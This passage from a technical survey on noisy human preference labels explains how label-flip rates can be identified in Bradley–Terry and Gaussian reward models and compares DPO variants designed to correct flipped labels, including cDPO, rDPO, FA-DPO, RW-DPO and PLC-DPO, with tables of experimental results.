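| A over C | 2 | 0.805 | 1.416 |

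The first two fitted margins add up to 1.552, but the third is only 1.416. The shortfall reveals the flips and even determines their rate. Let a, b and c be the three recorded win rates, each minus one half, and let δ = ½ − ε. Correcting each win rate for flips and applying the multiplication rule for odds from the first section gives

(δ + a)(δ + b)(δ − c) = (δ − a)(δ − b)(δ + c).

Most terms cancel when we multiply this out, which leaves

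(½ − ε)² = abc / (a + b − c).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.1848 × 0.1848 × 0.3046 / 0.0650 = 0.16, so ½ − ε is 0.4 or −0.4. The flip rate is either 10%, or 90% with the signs of all three margins reversed. If we assume raters are right more often than not, it is 10%. The formula fails if any two of the items have equal scores, because flips don't change an even split.

In practice this takes a lot of data. If the recorded win rate of A over C is one percentage point too high, the estimated flip rate falls to 5.8%, and if it is one point too low, the estimate rises to 13.4%. Raters would have to judge each pair about 3,300 times for the shortfall to reach two standard errors. With margins of 3, 3 and 6, about 50 judgments per pair would be enough, because flips are easier to detect when one answer should almost always win.

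If each pair can have its own flip rate, the win rates can't separate flipped labels from close calls, because three win rates can't determine two independent margins and three flip rates. For example, the same three win rates also fit true margins of 0.776, 0.776 and 1.552, with no flips in the first two comparisons and 3.2% flips between A and C.

The method also depends on the Bradley–Terry curve being right. Suppose no one makes mistakes, but half the raters perceive every margin as half its size and the other half as one and a half times its size. For true margins of 1, 1 and 2, the formula gives a flip rate of 9.0%. If raters' errors follow Thurstone's normal model, and A beats B and B beats C, each 68.5% of the time, the formula gives an impossible flip rate of −5%.

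Reward-model datasets usually have only two answers per prompt, so the scoring function has to link the comparisons. In the small scoring function from earlier sections, pairs that differ by one factual error have a margin of 1, and pairs that differ by two have a margin of 2. With 10% of labels flipped, the fitted margins are again 0.776 and 1.416. A linear function can't fit both margins without flips, but a neural network can fit them by giving the second error less weight than the first. To rule this out, the data must also include comparisons between answers with one error and answers with two. More flexible scoring functions require more such checks to identify the flip rate.

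### Estimating a flip rate from real labels

Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, estimated a constant flip rate for human experts. Materials scientists and physicists looked at diagrams of the electron energies in two crystals and chose the one with the flatter band, a feature associated with unusual electronic behaviour. The training set had 3,504 of these choices, and most were the only judgment made of their pair.

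The researchers trained a neural scoring function on four fifths of the comparisons and used the rest to estimate the flip rate together with a factor that rescales all the margins. They repeated this so that each fifth served once as the test set. Separating the training and test data matters because the network fitted its own training labels almost perfectly, including wrong ones. Most of the evidence about the flip rate comes from comparisons with large margins. At a margin of 5, the recorded label should match the prediction 99.3% of the time without flips and 89.5% of the time with 10% flips. At a margin of 0, it should match half the time in both cases.

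They checked the estimator on 2,714 comparisons whose labels came from a numerical flatness score, after reversing a known share at random. The table also shows an alternative margin, which approximates the scores with the denoising errors of a crystal-generating diffusion model:

| Labels reversed | Estimate from the scoring network | Estimate from the approximate margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 21.1% |
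| 5% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 27.8% | 38.3% |

For the experts' own labels, the scoring network gave an estimate of 5.0% (95% interval 0.8% to 9.2%), and the approximate margin gave 20.0%. A poor margin inflates the estimate because a confident but wrong prediction looks like a flipped label. The interval treats the fitted scores as correct, so it understates the uncertainty. The test is also easier than the real task in one respect, because a formula lacks people's hesitation over close calls.

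The 5% figure leaves out mistakes that the experts share, because the network learns those as part of the preference. Repeated judgments can at least show that a shared pattern exists. In a separate test, ten experts judged the same 200 pairs. If two experts each departed from the numerical score independently in 20% of cases, they would disagree with each other 32% of the time. In 44 of the 45 pairings of experts, the two disagreed less often than this kind of calculation predicts.

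Some of that agreement could arise because everyone tends to err on the same hard pairs. Okabe and colleagues therefore compared the experts with simulated raters who found some pairs difficult but shared no other criterion. Among pairs with similar differences in the numerical score, the experts disagreed 7.5 percentage points less often than they would if their errors were independent. The simulated raters' gap averaged 3.6 points and never reached 7.5 in 400 runs. This is good evidence that the experts shared a criterion that the score leaves out, but agreement can't show whether such a criterion reflects expertise or a shared bias.

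### Several raters with different flip rates

With a flip rate eᵣ for each rater r and a win probability p_pair for the first answer in each pair, the earlier formula for symmetric flips becomes

recorded win rate − ½ = (1 − 2eᵣ)(p_pair − ½).

The right-hand side is a number for the rater times a number for the pair. Doubling all the rater numbers and halving all the pair numbers leaves every product the same. Suppose rater 1 chooses the first answer 82% of the time in one pair and 66% in another, while rater 2 does so 66% and 58% of the time. Each row of this table fits all four results exactly:

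| Win probability, pair 1 | Win probability, pair 2 | Flip rate, rater 1 | Flip rate, rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.66 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 10% | 30% |
| 1.00 | 0.75 | 18% | 34% |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 90% | 70% |

The data do show that rater 2's labels contain half as much signal as rater 1's. They don't determine the overall scale, which distinguishes the first three rows from one another, or the sign, which distinguishes the last row from the second. Adding raters doesn't help, because each one adds another unknown flip rate.

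Developers can determine the scale with a rater known to be perfect, or with test questions whose answers are so clear that every wrong label must be a mistake. Additive margins can also determine it, as in the example with three items. Crowd-BT and DATELINE rely on additive margins, since both derive all their win probabilities from one set of scores.

### Signed trust

The signed-trust model of Hosseini and colleagues from the previous section multiplies each rater's margins by a trust factor αᵣ. Requiring margins to add up doesn't determine the size of αᵣ, because multiplying them all by the same factor keeps them additive. For example, if a rater perceives every difference at half its size, that rater's margins still add up.

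Their identifiability theorem states what overlapping comparisons can determine. It excludes raters with zero trust and makes two assumptions. First, a chain of comparisons must connect all the items. Second, shared comparisons must connect all the raters, with two raters linked if they both judged a pair of items whose scores differ.

A rater's win rate on a pair determines the product of the trust factor and the margin, because each win probability corresponds to exactly one input to the logistic function. If two raters judge the same pair, dividing one product by the other gives the ratio of their trust factors. For example, products of 2 and −1 mean that the second rater is half as sensitive to the margin as the first and tends to prefer the opposite item. Following the chain of raters gives all the trust factors up to one common multiplier, and following the chain of items then gives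 all the scores up to that multiplier and an added constant.

Setting the largest trust factor to 1 or −1 removes the multiplier but not its sign, so the ambiguity between an honest majority and a reversed one remains. Hosseini and colleagues' training method settles this by starting with equal trust and scores of zero, so that the first update follows the majority. In simulations with four raters and 200 runs per setting, the starting point made a large difference to how often the learned scores pointed the right way:

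| Raters | Scores start at zero | Scores start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

With large random scores, training adjusts the trust factors to fit an arbitrary ranking before the raters have had much influence on it.

The theorem doesn't cover these experiments, because the raters judged separate sets of pairs. Hosseini and colleagues say that a shared scoring network still links the raters during training, but that this is not an identifiability result. If the scoring function is linear, though, sharing it can identify the ratios between the raters' trust factors. When a rater's pairs vary enough in their features, that rater's labels determine the shared weights multiplied by the rater's trust factor, and comparing these products across raters gives the ratios. A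 flexible network could weaken the link by treating one rater's items differently from another's.

### Scores with a learned variance

Instead of describing the raters, a Gaussian reward model gives each answer its own amount of uncertainty. It drops Thurstone's Case V assumption that perceived values fluctuate equally for every item. The perceived value of answer i follows a normal distribution with mean rᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ, and a neural network computes both numbers from the prompt and the answer. The win probability is

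P(i beats j) = Φ( (rᵢ − rⱼ) / √(sᵢ² + sⱼ²) ),

where Φ(z) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z. A Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement about an answer only through smaller margins. The Gaussian model can give a divisive answer a high mean and a large standard deviation.

Adding a constant to all the means leaves every win probability the same, and so does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. For example, an answer with mean 1 beats one with mean 0 in 76% of comparisons if both standard deviations are 1, and the result is the same if the means are 10 and 0 and both standard deviations are 10.

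Shifting all the scores by the same amount, or rescaling their means and standard deviations together, changes only the zero point and the units. Every win probability stays the same, and so does the top-ranked answer, even if developers rank answers by their mean minus some multiple of their standard deviation. With a single pair, by contrast, the uncertainty is about the raters, because we don't know whether they would choose A in 82% or 90% of comparisons if they made no mistakes.

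The Gaussian model has a more serious ambiguity when each answer appears in only one pair. Suppose A's mean is 0.5 higher than B's and their variances add up to 2. A then wins 64% of comparisons however the variance is divided between them. If each variance is 1, A is also better at the 25th percentile of perceived value, but if A's variance is 1.9 and B's is 0.1, B is better there. A cautious rule that selects by the 25th percentile could therefore choose either answer, depending on a split that the win rate doesn't reveal. Comparing each answer with several others can resolve this. For example, comparing four answers in all six pairs gives six win rates for the six means and variances that remain unknown once we fix the zero point and the units. With only two answers per prompt, separating the variances depends on what the network learns from similar answers elsewhere in the data.

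A learned variance doesn't separate mistakes from differences in taste either. If raters mislabel a pair 10% of the time, the model can fit those labels with a larger variance.

### Fixing the scale with two anchors

Fang and colleagues add information about single answers. Each answer receives two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, which record whether its perceived value reaches a low threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard normal curve with areas to their left equal to the answer's chances of passing. Then

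r − τ₁ = s z₁ and r − τ₂ = s z₂.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the standard deviation, and substituting it back gives the mean:

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂), r = τ₁ + s z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. An answer that passes the low threshold 84% of the time and the high one 16% of the time has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. An answer that passes the low threshold 69% of the time and the high one 31% of the time has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2. With a single threshold, we would have only one equation for two unknowns, the mean and the standard deviation.

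The solution uses no comparisons, so in theory the anchors alone identify both functions and the comparisons only add data. In practice, each answer has one pair of anchor labels rather than known chances of passing, so the network has to estimate those chances from similar answers. Fang and colleagues prove an error bound for this case that depends on the size of the smaller of the two datasets. For functions with bounded second derivatives and ten feature dimensions, halving the bound takes 128 times as much of the scarcer data. In their simulations, where the anchors came from the same distributions as the preferences, the method recovered the means and standard deviations.

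The anchors in their language-model experiments came from other models instead of human raters. One set used scores from Skywork, an existing reward model. For two others, the language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded each answer on six qualities. The thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of the resulting scores. The table gives accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter reward models:

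| Method | MultiPref, RewardBench | MultiPref, PPE-P | HelpSteer2, RewardBench | HelpSteer2, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 72.6% | 60.4% | 87.1% | 60.4% |
| Gaussian, no anchors | 78.3% | 60.9% | 88.2% | 60.4% |
| Skywork anchors | 82.9% | 61.3% | 88.0% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors | 80.7% | 60.5% | 88.8% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors | 83.1% | 61.0% | 87.6% | 61.3% |

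The gains are clear on RewardBench after training on MultiPref and small elsewhere. Part of them probably comes from the quality of the anchor labels. Skywork scores 93.1% on RewardBench, higher than any model in the table, so training on its anchors transfers some of its accuracy. Copying can't explain all of the gains, since the model trained with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors slightly outperformed DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself, which scored 81.7%. The experiments don't include a Bradley–Terry model trained with the same anchor labels, which would have helped to separate the value of the extra labels from the value of a learned variance.

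These anchors also don't meet the theorem's assumptions. Skywork gives an answer the same score every time, so the answer always passes a threshold or always fails it, and the labels contain no information about disagreement between people. The learned standard deviation may instead reflect how hard it is to predict Skywork's score. The anchors did weaken the strong correlation between the learned means and standard deviations, but this doesn't show that the standard deviation measures human disagreement.

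Fang and colleagues also tested 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref by using them to select a language model's answers and to train the language model. They treated the scores from another reward model, UltraRM-13b, as the true ones. In best-of-N selection with up to 64 answers to each of 500 prompts, all the anchored models beat the alternatives, and the one with Skywork anchors did best. Ranking answers by a low percentile of their predicted score distribution, which penalizes answers with uncertain scores, improved the results further.

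They then trained the language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The true score stayed high with the anchored models but soon fell with the unanchored Gaussian model and the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels. Those two had done about as well as the soft-label model in best-of-N selection. Anchors from strong models therefore seem useful in practice, but it is less certain that they help by identifying the variance. Agreement with UltraRM-13b also isn't the same as agreement with people.

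### How much one label can reveal

Even perfect knowledge of the scores wouldn't show which individual labels are wrong. Suppose A leads B by a known margin d, and the label is equally likely to be faithful or reversed. The best guess is that a label for A is faithful and a label for B is reversed. This guess is wrong exactly when the rater's original preference went against the margin, which happens with probability

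1 − σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(d)).

At a margin of 2, the error rate is 12%. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) prove in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that no method can do better with one label per comparison.

Equal odds are a convenient starting point, but flips are usually rarer. The last column below applies Bayes' rule for a flip rate of 10%:

| Margin | Smallest possible error with equal odds | Chance that a label for the lower-scoring answer is a flip, with 10% flips |
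|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 27% | 23% |
| 2 | 12% | 45% |
| 3 | 5% | 69% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 94% |

When 10% of labels are flipped, a surprising label is more likely to be an honest choice than a mistake at any margin below 2.20, though only slightly more likely at a margin of 2. A method that aims to make as few errors as possible should therefore leave every label below 2.20 unchanged, even though it then misses every flip in that range.

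Finding all the flips in a large dataset is much harder. If every margin is 2 and the odds are equal, the best possible method misclassifies about 1,190 of 10,000 labels. To reduce the expected errors to one, every margin would have to be about 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000. Luo and colleagues prove that margins slightly above log n suffice to recover all the flips among n comparisons as n grows. With equal odds, if a fixed share of the margins stays below some limit as n grows, the chance of classifying every label correctly tends to zero.

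Repeated labels can be used to estimate the flip rate once the margin is known from another source. If the win probability without mistakes is 0.90 and the recorded win rate is 0.82, the flip rate must be 10%. A single label isn't enough for this estimate, and even repeated labels don't help if the two answers have equal scores.

Lopsided comparisons give little information about the size of the margins, so the estimated scale depends mainly on close calls. A close call with a flipped label looks just like an ordinary upset. As Luo and colleagues point out, these flips therefore bias the estimated scale even if a method detects every obvious mistake.

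### Mistakes that look like a different preference

Flips that depend on the answers' features can be impossible to detect even in clear comparisons. Suppose the more accurate answer is always better, and it is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. If raters always choose the longer answer, 20% of their labels are wrong. A scoring function based on length fits every label, so the data contain no sign of a mistake. Collecting more labels, repeating comparisons or adding raters with the same habit would only add support for the wrong function.

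Luo and colleagues describe the general case, in which the wrong labels are exactly those on which the true scoring function and another one disagree. All the labels then match the other function, so ordinary DPO moves toward it. Their reliability-weighted DPO starts from the ordinary solution and stays nearby. Their guarantees exclude this case by assuming that the starting point already ranks answers roughly correctly.

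Developers can detect such a bias only with information from outside the comparisons, such as expert checks of accuracy on a sample of pairs. Changing an answer's length, as Yang and colleagues did with legal documents, can show that length influences raters, but not whether that influence is a mistake.

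## How well do corrections for instance-dependent noise work?

Most proposed corrections for noisy preferences are modified versions of DPO. The oldest assume that every label is equally likely to be flipped. Newer ones use the answers' features or the language model's own scores to try to identify which labels are wrong. Researchers have tested nearly all of them on labels they flipped themselves, so the results depend heavily on how they chose those labels.

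### Corrections for a constant flip rate

Let p be the model's probability for the recorded label. In plain DPO, each label pushes the margin toward the recorded winner with a weight of 1 − p. The corrections differ mainly in how they change this weight.

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, replaces each label with a soft label of 1 − ε, where ε is the flip rate the developer assumes. The weight becomes 1 − p − ε, so a label stops increasing the margin when p reaches 1 − ε. If ε is 10%, this happens at a margin of 2.20, so no single label can drive the margin to infinity.

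However, cDPO adds to the effect of the flips instead of undoing it. In the previous section's example, 10% flips reduce answer A's win rate against B from 90% to 82%, so plain DPO learns a margin of 1.52 instead of 2.20. cDPO in effect flips another 10% of the labels, which lowers the target win rate to 75.6% (0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18) and the margin to 1.13.

Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, adds a constant c to every weight so that the flips cancel on average. If the faithful label favours A and p is the model's probability for A, the average push toward A is

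(1 − ε)(1 − p + c) − ε(p + c) = 1 − p − ε + (1 − 2ε)c.

This equals the clean-label weight of 1 − p when c = ε/(1 − 2ε), so c is 0.125 for 10% flips. With the right flip rate and unlimited data, rDPO learns the true margin of 2.20. It works less well with one label per pair, because the push never falls below 0.125, even after the model fits a label perfectly. A flexible network can therefore keep lowering the loss forever by widening its margins.

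### Predicting the flip rate from the answers

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each comparison its own flip rate and predict it from features. Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), uses the flip formula from earlier sections. The recorded label has probability q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p, and the loss is −log q. As the margin grows, p rises at a rate of p(1 − p), so q rises at a rate of (1 − 2ε)p(1 − p). Dividing by q gives the weight

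(1 − 2ε)p(1 − p) / (ε + (1 − 2ε)p).

For p = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the weight is 0.072 / 0.18 = 0.40. The weight also equals the probability that the label is faithful, minus p. Here a faithful label for the recorded winner (probability 0.9 × 0.1) and a flipped one (0.1 × 0.9) are equally likely, so the weight is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.40.

The table compares the weights at a flip rate of 10%:

| Model's probability for the label | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
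|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.115 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.025 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.225 | 0.09 |

FA-DPO gives almost no weight to a label that is very unlikely under the model, while rDPO gives such a label its largest weight. If the predicted flip rate is above one half, FA-DPO's weight turns negative, and training pushes the model toward the other answer.

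For a constant ε, this is the non-convex flip loss described in the section on unreliable raters. FA-DPO adds a logistic regression that predicts ε from six features of the comparison: the average and the absolute difference of the two answers' lengths, log-probabilities and DPO scores. Swapping the answers changes none of these features, so the predicted flip rate is the same whichever answer the rater prefers. FA-DPO can therefore represent raters who make more mistakes on long answers, but not raters who favour the longer answer.

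Training starts with a warm-up of ordinary DPO, which gives the language model some preferences to check the labels against. It then alternates between two kinds of update, both of which lower the same loss:

- With the language model fixed, several steps adjust the flip model. They raise ε for comparisons where p is below one half and lower it where p is above one half. If the language model often contradicts the labels on long answers, the predicted flip rate rises for all long answers.
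- With the flip model fixed, several steps adjust the language model using the weights above.

Xu and colleagues prove one theorem about each half of this procedure. Their consistency theorem shows that minimizing the loss on noisy labels gives the same best model as ordinary DPO on clean labels if the flip rate is correct for every comparison. Their convergence theorem shows that gradient descent quickly finds the correct flip model if the preference model is already correct and its win probabilities stay away from one half. Each theorem assumes what the other half of the training is supposed to provide, so they don't show that alternating between the two halves finds the correct flip model or the correct preference model.

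Using the difference in scores (the margin) to estimate the flip rate makes it harder to separate flips from preferences. Suppose the true margins are 1 and 2 and there are no flips. Margins of 1.5 and 3, with flip rates of 13.6% and 7.9%, predict the same win rates. If the flip rate can fall as the margin grows, it can hide an error in the scale of the scores.

### How FA-DPO performed on simulated flips

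Xu and colleagues created the flips with another logistic model based on the same kinds of features. They adjusted this model so that between 10% and 40% of labels had a predicted flip probability above 0.8, then reversed only those labels. To make the test less favourable to FA-DPO, they let its flip model use only the length features.

The flips still followed a fixed rule, and FA-DPO's flip model included some of the features in that rule. The flip rate was 100% for some comparisons and zero for the rest, so a method that learns the rule, unlike a constant-rate correction, can reverse the wrong labels and lose almost no information.

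The table gives results for Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback. Accuracy is the share of unaltered test comparisons in which the preferred answer received the higher DPO score.

| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
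| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

FA-DPO was more accurate with 40% flips than with 10%, perhaps because the rule is easier to detect when it affects more of the data. It also outperformed DPO on larger models. With 40% flips, FA-DPO's accuracy was 78.9% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 65.0% for DPO, and 78.5% on Mistral-7B, compared with 62.1%.

The written answers improved much less on UltraFeedback. With 40% of the preference labels flipped, a judge model preferred Pythia's answers after FA-DPO training to its answers before preference training 69.8% of the time. The figures were 67% for cDPO and 64% for DPO, even though DPO's accuracy was close to chance.

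The gains were much larger on HH-Golden, a version of HH-RLHF with better preferred answers. The preferred answers are so easy to recognize that DPO reached 98.9% accuracy without flipped labels. A flipped label in this dataset usually teaches the model to write a clearly worse answer. With 40% of labels flipped, the win rate was 78.6% for FA-DPO, 54.1% for rDPO and 26.9% for DPO. With 20% flipped, the warm-up raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99%.

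These results are good evidence that FA-DPO can undo flips that follow a simple rule based on observable features. Human mistakes are unlikely to be this orderly, and Xu and colleagues didn't test flips that favour one kind of answer.

### A reliability weight for each comparison

Luo and colleagues' reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO), published in October 2026, gives each comparison its own weight w instead of predicting reliability from features. The weight is 1 minus the flip rate, so the recorded label has probability wp + (1 − w)(1 − p).

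With a free weight for every label, maximizing the likelihood would set w to 1 wherever p is above one half and to 0 wherever it is below. Training would then reverse every label that the model contradicts. RW-DPO prevents this by adding a penalty for lowering w. In terms of u = −log w, which is 0 for a fully trusted label, the penalty is

λu − u²/(2a) for u up to aλ, and aλ²/2 beyond that.

The penalty starts with a slope of λ, so a mild disagreement leaves the weight w at exactly 1. It then levels off, so it stays finite even for a complete reversal (w = 0).

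R3M, a method from 2024, adds a separate shift to each comparison's margin and penalizes it by λ per unit, with no upper limit. Minimizing over the shift caps the size of the loss gradient with respect to the margin at λ. If λ is 0.3, every label to which the model gives a probability below 0.7 receives a shift. Many of these labels are correct, and the wrong ones still produce a gradient of size 0.3.

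RW-DPO divides each margin by a measure of how much the margins vary, then uses this scaled margin to set the label's weight. Without the scaling, the method would flag more and more labels as the margins grow during training. In the language-model tests, a label kept its full weight unless its scaled margin was below −0.85. Under the update rule, w settles at about 0.90 for a scaled margin of −1 and 0.64 for −2. It never falls below 0.54, so these tests never reversed a label, but they could still weaken one substantially. A weight of 0.64 corresponds to a 36% flip rate, and for a label with p = 0.1 it reduces the push from 0.90 to about 0.06.

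### Recovering a known preference

Luo and colleagues first tested RW-DPO on simulated data with a linear scoring function. They tuned every method using clean labels for a fifth of the comparisons, which developers rarely have.

Under random flips, all the methods found nearly the same direction for the vector of feature weights, and the corrections mainly improved the estimate of its length. The average error in the whole vector, relative to its true length, was 0.381 for RW-DPO and 0.632 for DPO. A likelihood with one constant flip rate did almost as well as RW-DPO, with an error of 0.385.

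To make the flips depend on features, they reversed labels more often when a feature unrelated to the true preference was large. If the features had a skewed distribution, these flips also pulled the fitted preference in the wrong direction. The table gives the angle between the fitted and true weights in radians:

| Labels flipped | DPO | RW-DPO | DPO with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.277 | 0.242 | 0.153 |
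| 20% | 0.424 | 0.376 | 0.153 |
| 30% | 0.645 | 0.625 | 0.153 |
| 40% | 1.016 | 1.022 | 0.153 |
| Average | 0.591 | 0.566 | 0.153 |

RW-DPO reduced the average error from 33.9 to 32.4 degrees, while true labels would have reduced it to 8.8. It therefore removed only about 6% of the error that the flipped labels caused. It removed 28% when 10% of the labels were wrong and none when 40% were. It still had the lowest average error of the methods tested, which didn't include FA-DPO.

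The improvement is probably small because RW-DPO stays close to the ordinary DPO fit it starts from, and these flips had already pulled that fit toward the irrelevant feature.

RW-DPO did much better when only easy comparisons had wrong labels. When labels were flipped only on pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5, it flagged 95% of the flipped labels and only 0.8% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO, another method that corrects individual labels, flagged 99% of the flipped labels but also 15% of the correct ones. A method closely related to R3M flagged 99% of the flipped labels and 35% of the correct ones.

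### Tests on language models

*PLC-DPO* treats each label as possibly faithful, flipped or tied. It takes the margin in favour of the recorded winner and standardizes it using a running mean and standard deviation over recent pairs. A high result counts as evidence for a faithful label, a low one for a flip, and one near zero for a tie. The method converts this evidence into three weights that add up to 1 and uses them to mix the ordinary DPO loss, the loss for the reversed label and a loss that pulls the margin toward zero. It then blends this mixture with the ordinary DPO loss.

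Subtracting the average margin can make a label look flipped even when the model agrees with it. If the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a pair with a margin of 0.5 is one standard deviation below average. With equal starting weights and neutral settings, PLC-DPO gives this pair a flip weight of 79%. This may explain why it flagged so many correct labels in the simulations.

Luo and colleagues compared the methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons with some labels flipped at random. They trained each model for two epochs and used a Skywork reward model to judge the answers. The table gives win rates against DPO trained on the unaltered labels.

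| Method | No flips added | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO both kept a win rate of about 54% with 30% of labels flipped at random, while cDPO did worse than plain DPO even though it used the true flip rate. But random flips are a comparatively easy case, and these tests included no flips that depended on the answers.

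The two methods seemed to correct different labels. When 30% of the labels were flipped, 51% of RW-DPO's total correction fell on flipped pairs. For PLC-DPO the figure was 30%, the same as if it had spread its corrections at random. But even RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flips, along with 11–13% of the correct labels.

*PLC-DPO* reports better detection in its own tests. With 20% of labels flipped, a randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unaltered pair 73% of the time. The conflict could come from when the weights were measured. The 73% figure uses flip weights accumulated during training. Luo and colleagues recorded RW-DPO's weights during the second epoch but reconstructed PLC-DPO's from the finished model, which had already trained on every label twice. Once a model has learned the wrong labels, its predictions agree with them, so the reconstruction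 may understate how well PLC-DPO detected flips earlier in training.

The tie category contributed less than the flip category. In *PLC-DPO*'s tests without added flips, removing the tie category lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flip category lowered it to 51.6%. The tie weight responded only slightly to human disagreement. In MultiPref, it averaged 0.081 when raters were unanimous and 0.100 when most called a tie.

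### Changing the loss

Some methods don't estimate the reliability of individual labels at all. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use a loss ℓ for which ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) always equals the same constant K. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1 − σ(Δ). With a flip rate of ε, the average loss is

(1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) + εℓ(−Δ) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(Δ) + εK.

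Flipping labels at a constant rate ε rescales and shifts the loss without changing which scores minimize it, so the developer doesn't need to know ε. The sigmoid loss gives each label a weight of p(1 − p), which is only 0.09 at p = 0.1.

The disadvantage is that the margins between scores are no longer meaningful. If A wins 70% of its comparisons with B, the average sigmoid loss keeps falling as A's lead grows, so the best margin is infinite. Nishimori and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the method still learns the right order. They also prove that a policy trained on correctly ordered scores has a higher average true reward than the reference model. This guarantee is weak, since the policy could still be far from the best one.

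Nishimori and colleagues extend the guarantee to flips that are more common in one direction, and give the example of a rater who favours GPT-4's answers regardless of quality. The extension works if the flips favour an answer's position and developers randomize the order in which answers appear. It doesn't cover a preference for GPT-4, because such a bias, like the preference for longer answers described earlier, can make the worse answer win most comparisons. A symmetric loss then learns to rank the worse answer higher. They do acknowledge that their analysis assumes instance-independent noise.

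In the experiments with random flips, symmetric losses clearly helped. One network learned from noisy comparisons which of two handwritten digits was larger. With 40% of the comparisons flipped, it ordered 68.8% of test pairs correctly with the symmetric sigmoid loss and 58.3% with the logistic loss. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, also with 40% flipped, the win rate against reference answers was 60.7% with the sigmoid loss and 55.5% with DPO.

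### Reweighting and filtering comparisons

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, train a second network to weight the comparisons. If labels for A have weight g_A and labels for B have weight g_B, weighted DPO learns the margin

log(q / (1 − q)) + log(g_A / g_B),

where q is now A's recorded win rate. The right ratio of weights cancels the effect of the flips. In the example where flips reduce A's win rate from 90% to 82%, labels for A need about twice the weight of labels for B.

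Choosing this ratio requires knowing the true preference. Qu and colleagues prove that their method recovers the clean solution if it can adjust the weights using clean preference data. Such data are scarce, so in practice they translate each prompt into Chinese and back, and look for weights that keep the model's preferences the same for both versions. This can reveal unstable preferences but not a stable bias. For example, a model that always prefers the longer answer will make the same choice however the prompt is worded.

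Other methods estimate which labels are reliable and remove or reweight the rest:

- *ROPO* (2024) combines filtering with a noise-tolerant loss. It can discard a suspicious comparison but not reverse it.
- *RE-PO* weights each comparison by the estimated probability that its label is correct. Its guarantee of recovering the raters' true reliability requires perfectly calibrated predictions.
- Liu et al. (2026), in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, first train on a subset filtered by consensus, then use the resulting model to relabel the other comparisons.
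- The collaborative method in *Two Minds Better Than One* trains two reward models in parallel, and each helps to filter the other's data.

These methods can remove useful labels along with wrong ones. In *PLC-DPO*'s tests with no added flips, ROPO won 59.6% of comparisons with DPO after training on UltraFeedback, but only 34.6% after training on the Nectar dataset. When 30% of Nectar's labels were flipped, ROPO won 69.3% of comparisons with DPO trained on the same labels. On Nectar, filtering therefore helped when the labels were very noisy but made results much worse when most of them were probably right.

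Pan and colleagues' reward-modeling method uses optimal transport, which measures how far apart two distributions are by how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. In their tests with different amounts of noise, the chance that a label was flipped depended only on the true label, so these tests don't show how well the method handles errors that depend on the prompt or the answers.

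### Why do the corrections help when no flips are added?

Several of these methods also improve on DPO when trained with the original labels. In Luo and colleagues' tests, RW-DPO had a win rate of 52.8% and PLC-DPO 53.8% against DPO trained on the same data. The sigmoid loss raised the Llama model's win rate on UltraFeedback from 60.3% to 63.3%. FA-DPO improved Pythia's accuracy on UltraFeedback by almost five percentage points but left its win rate unchanged.

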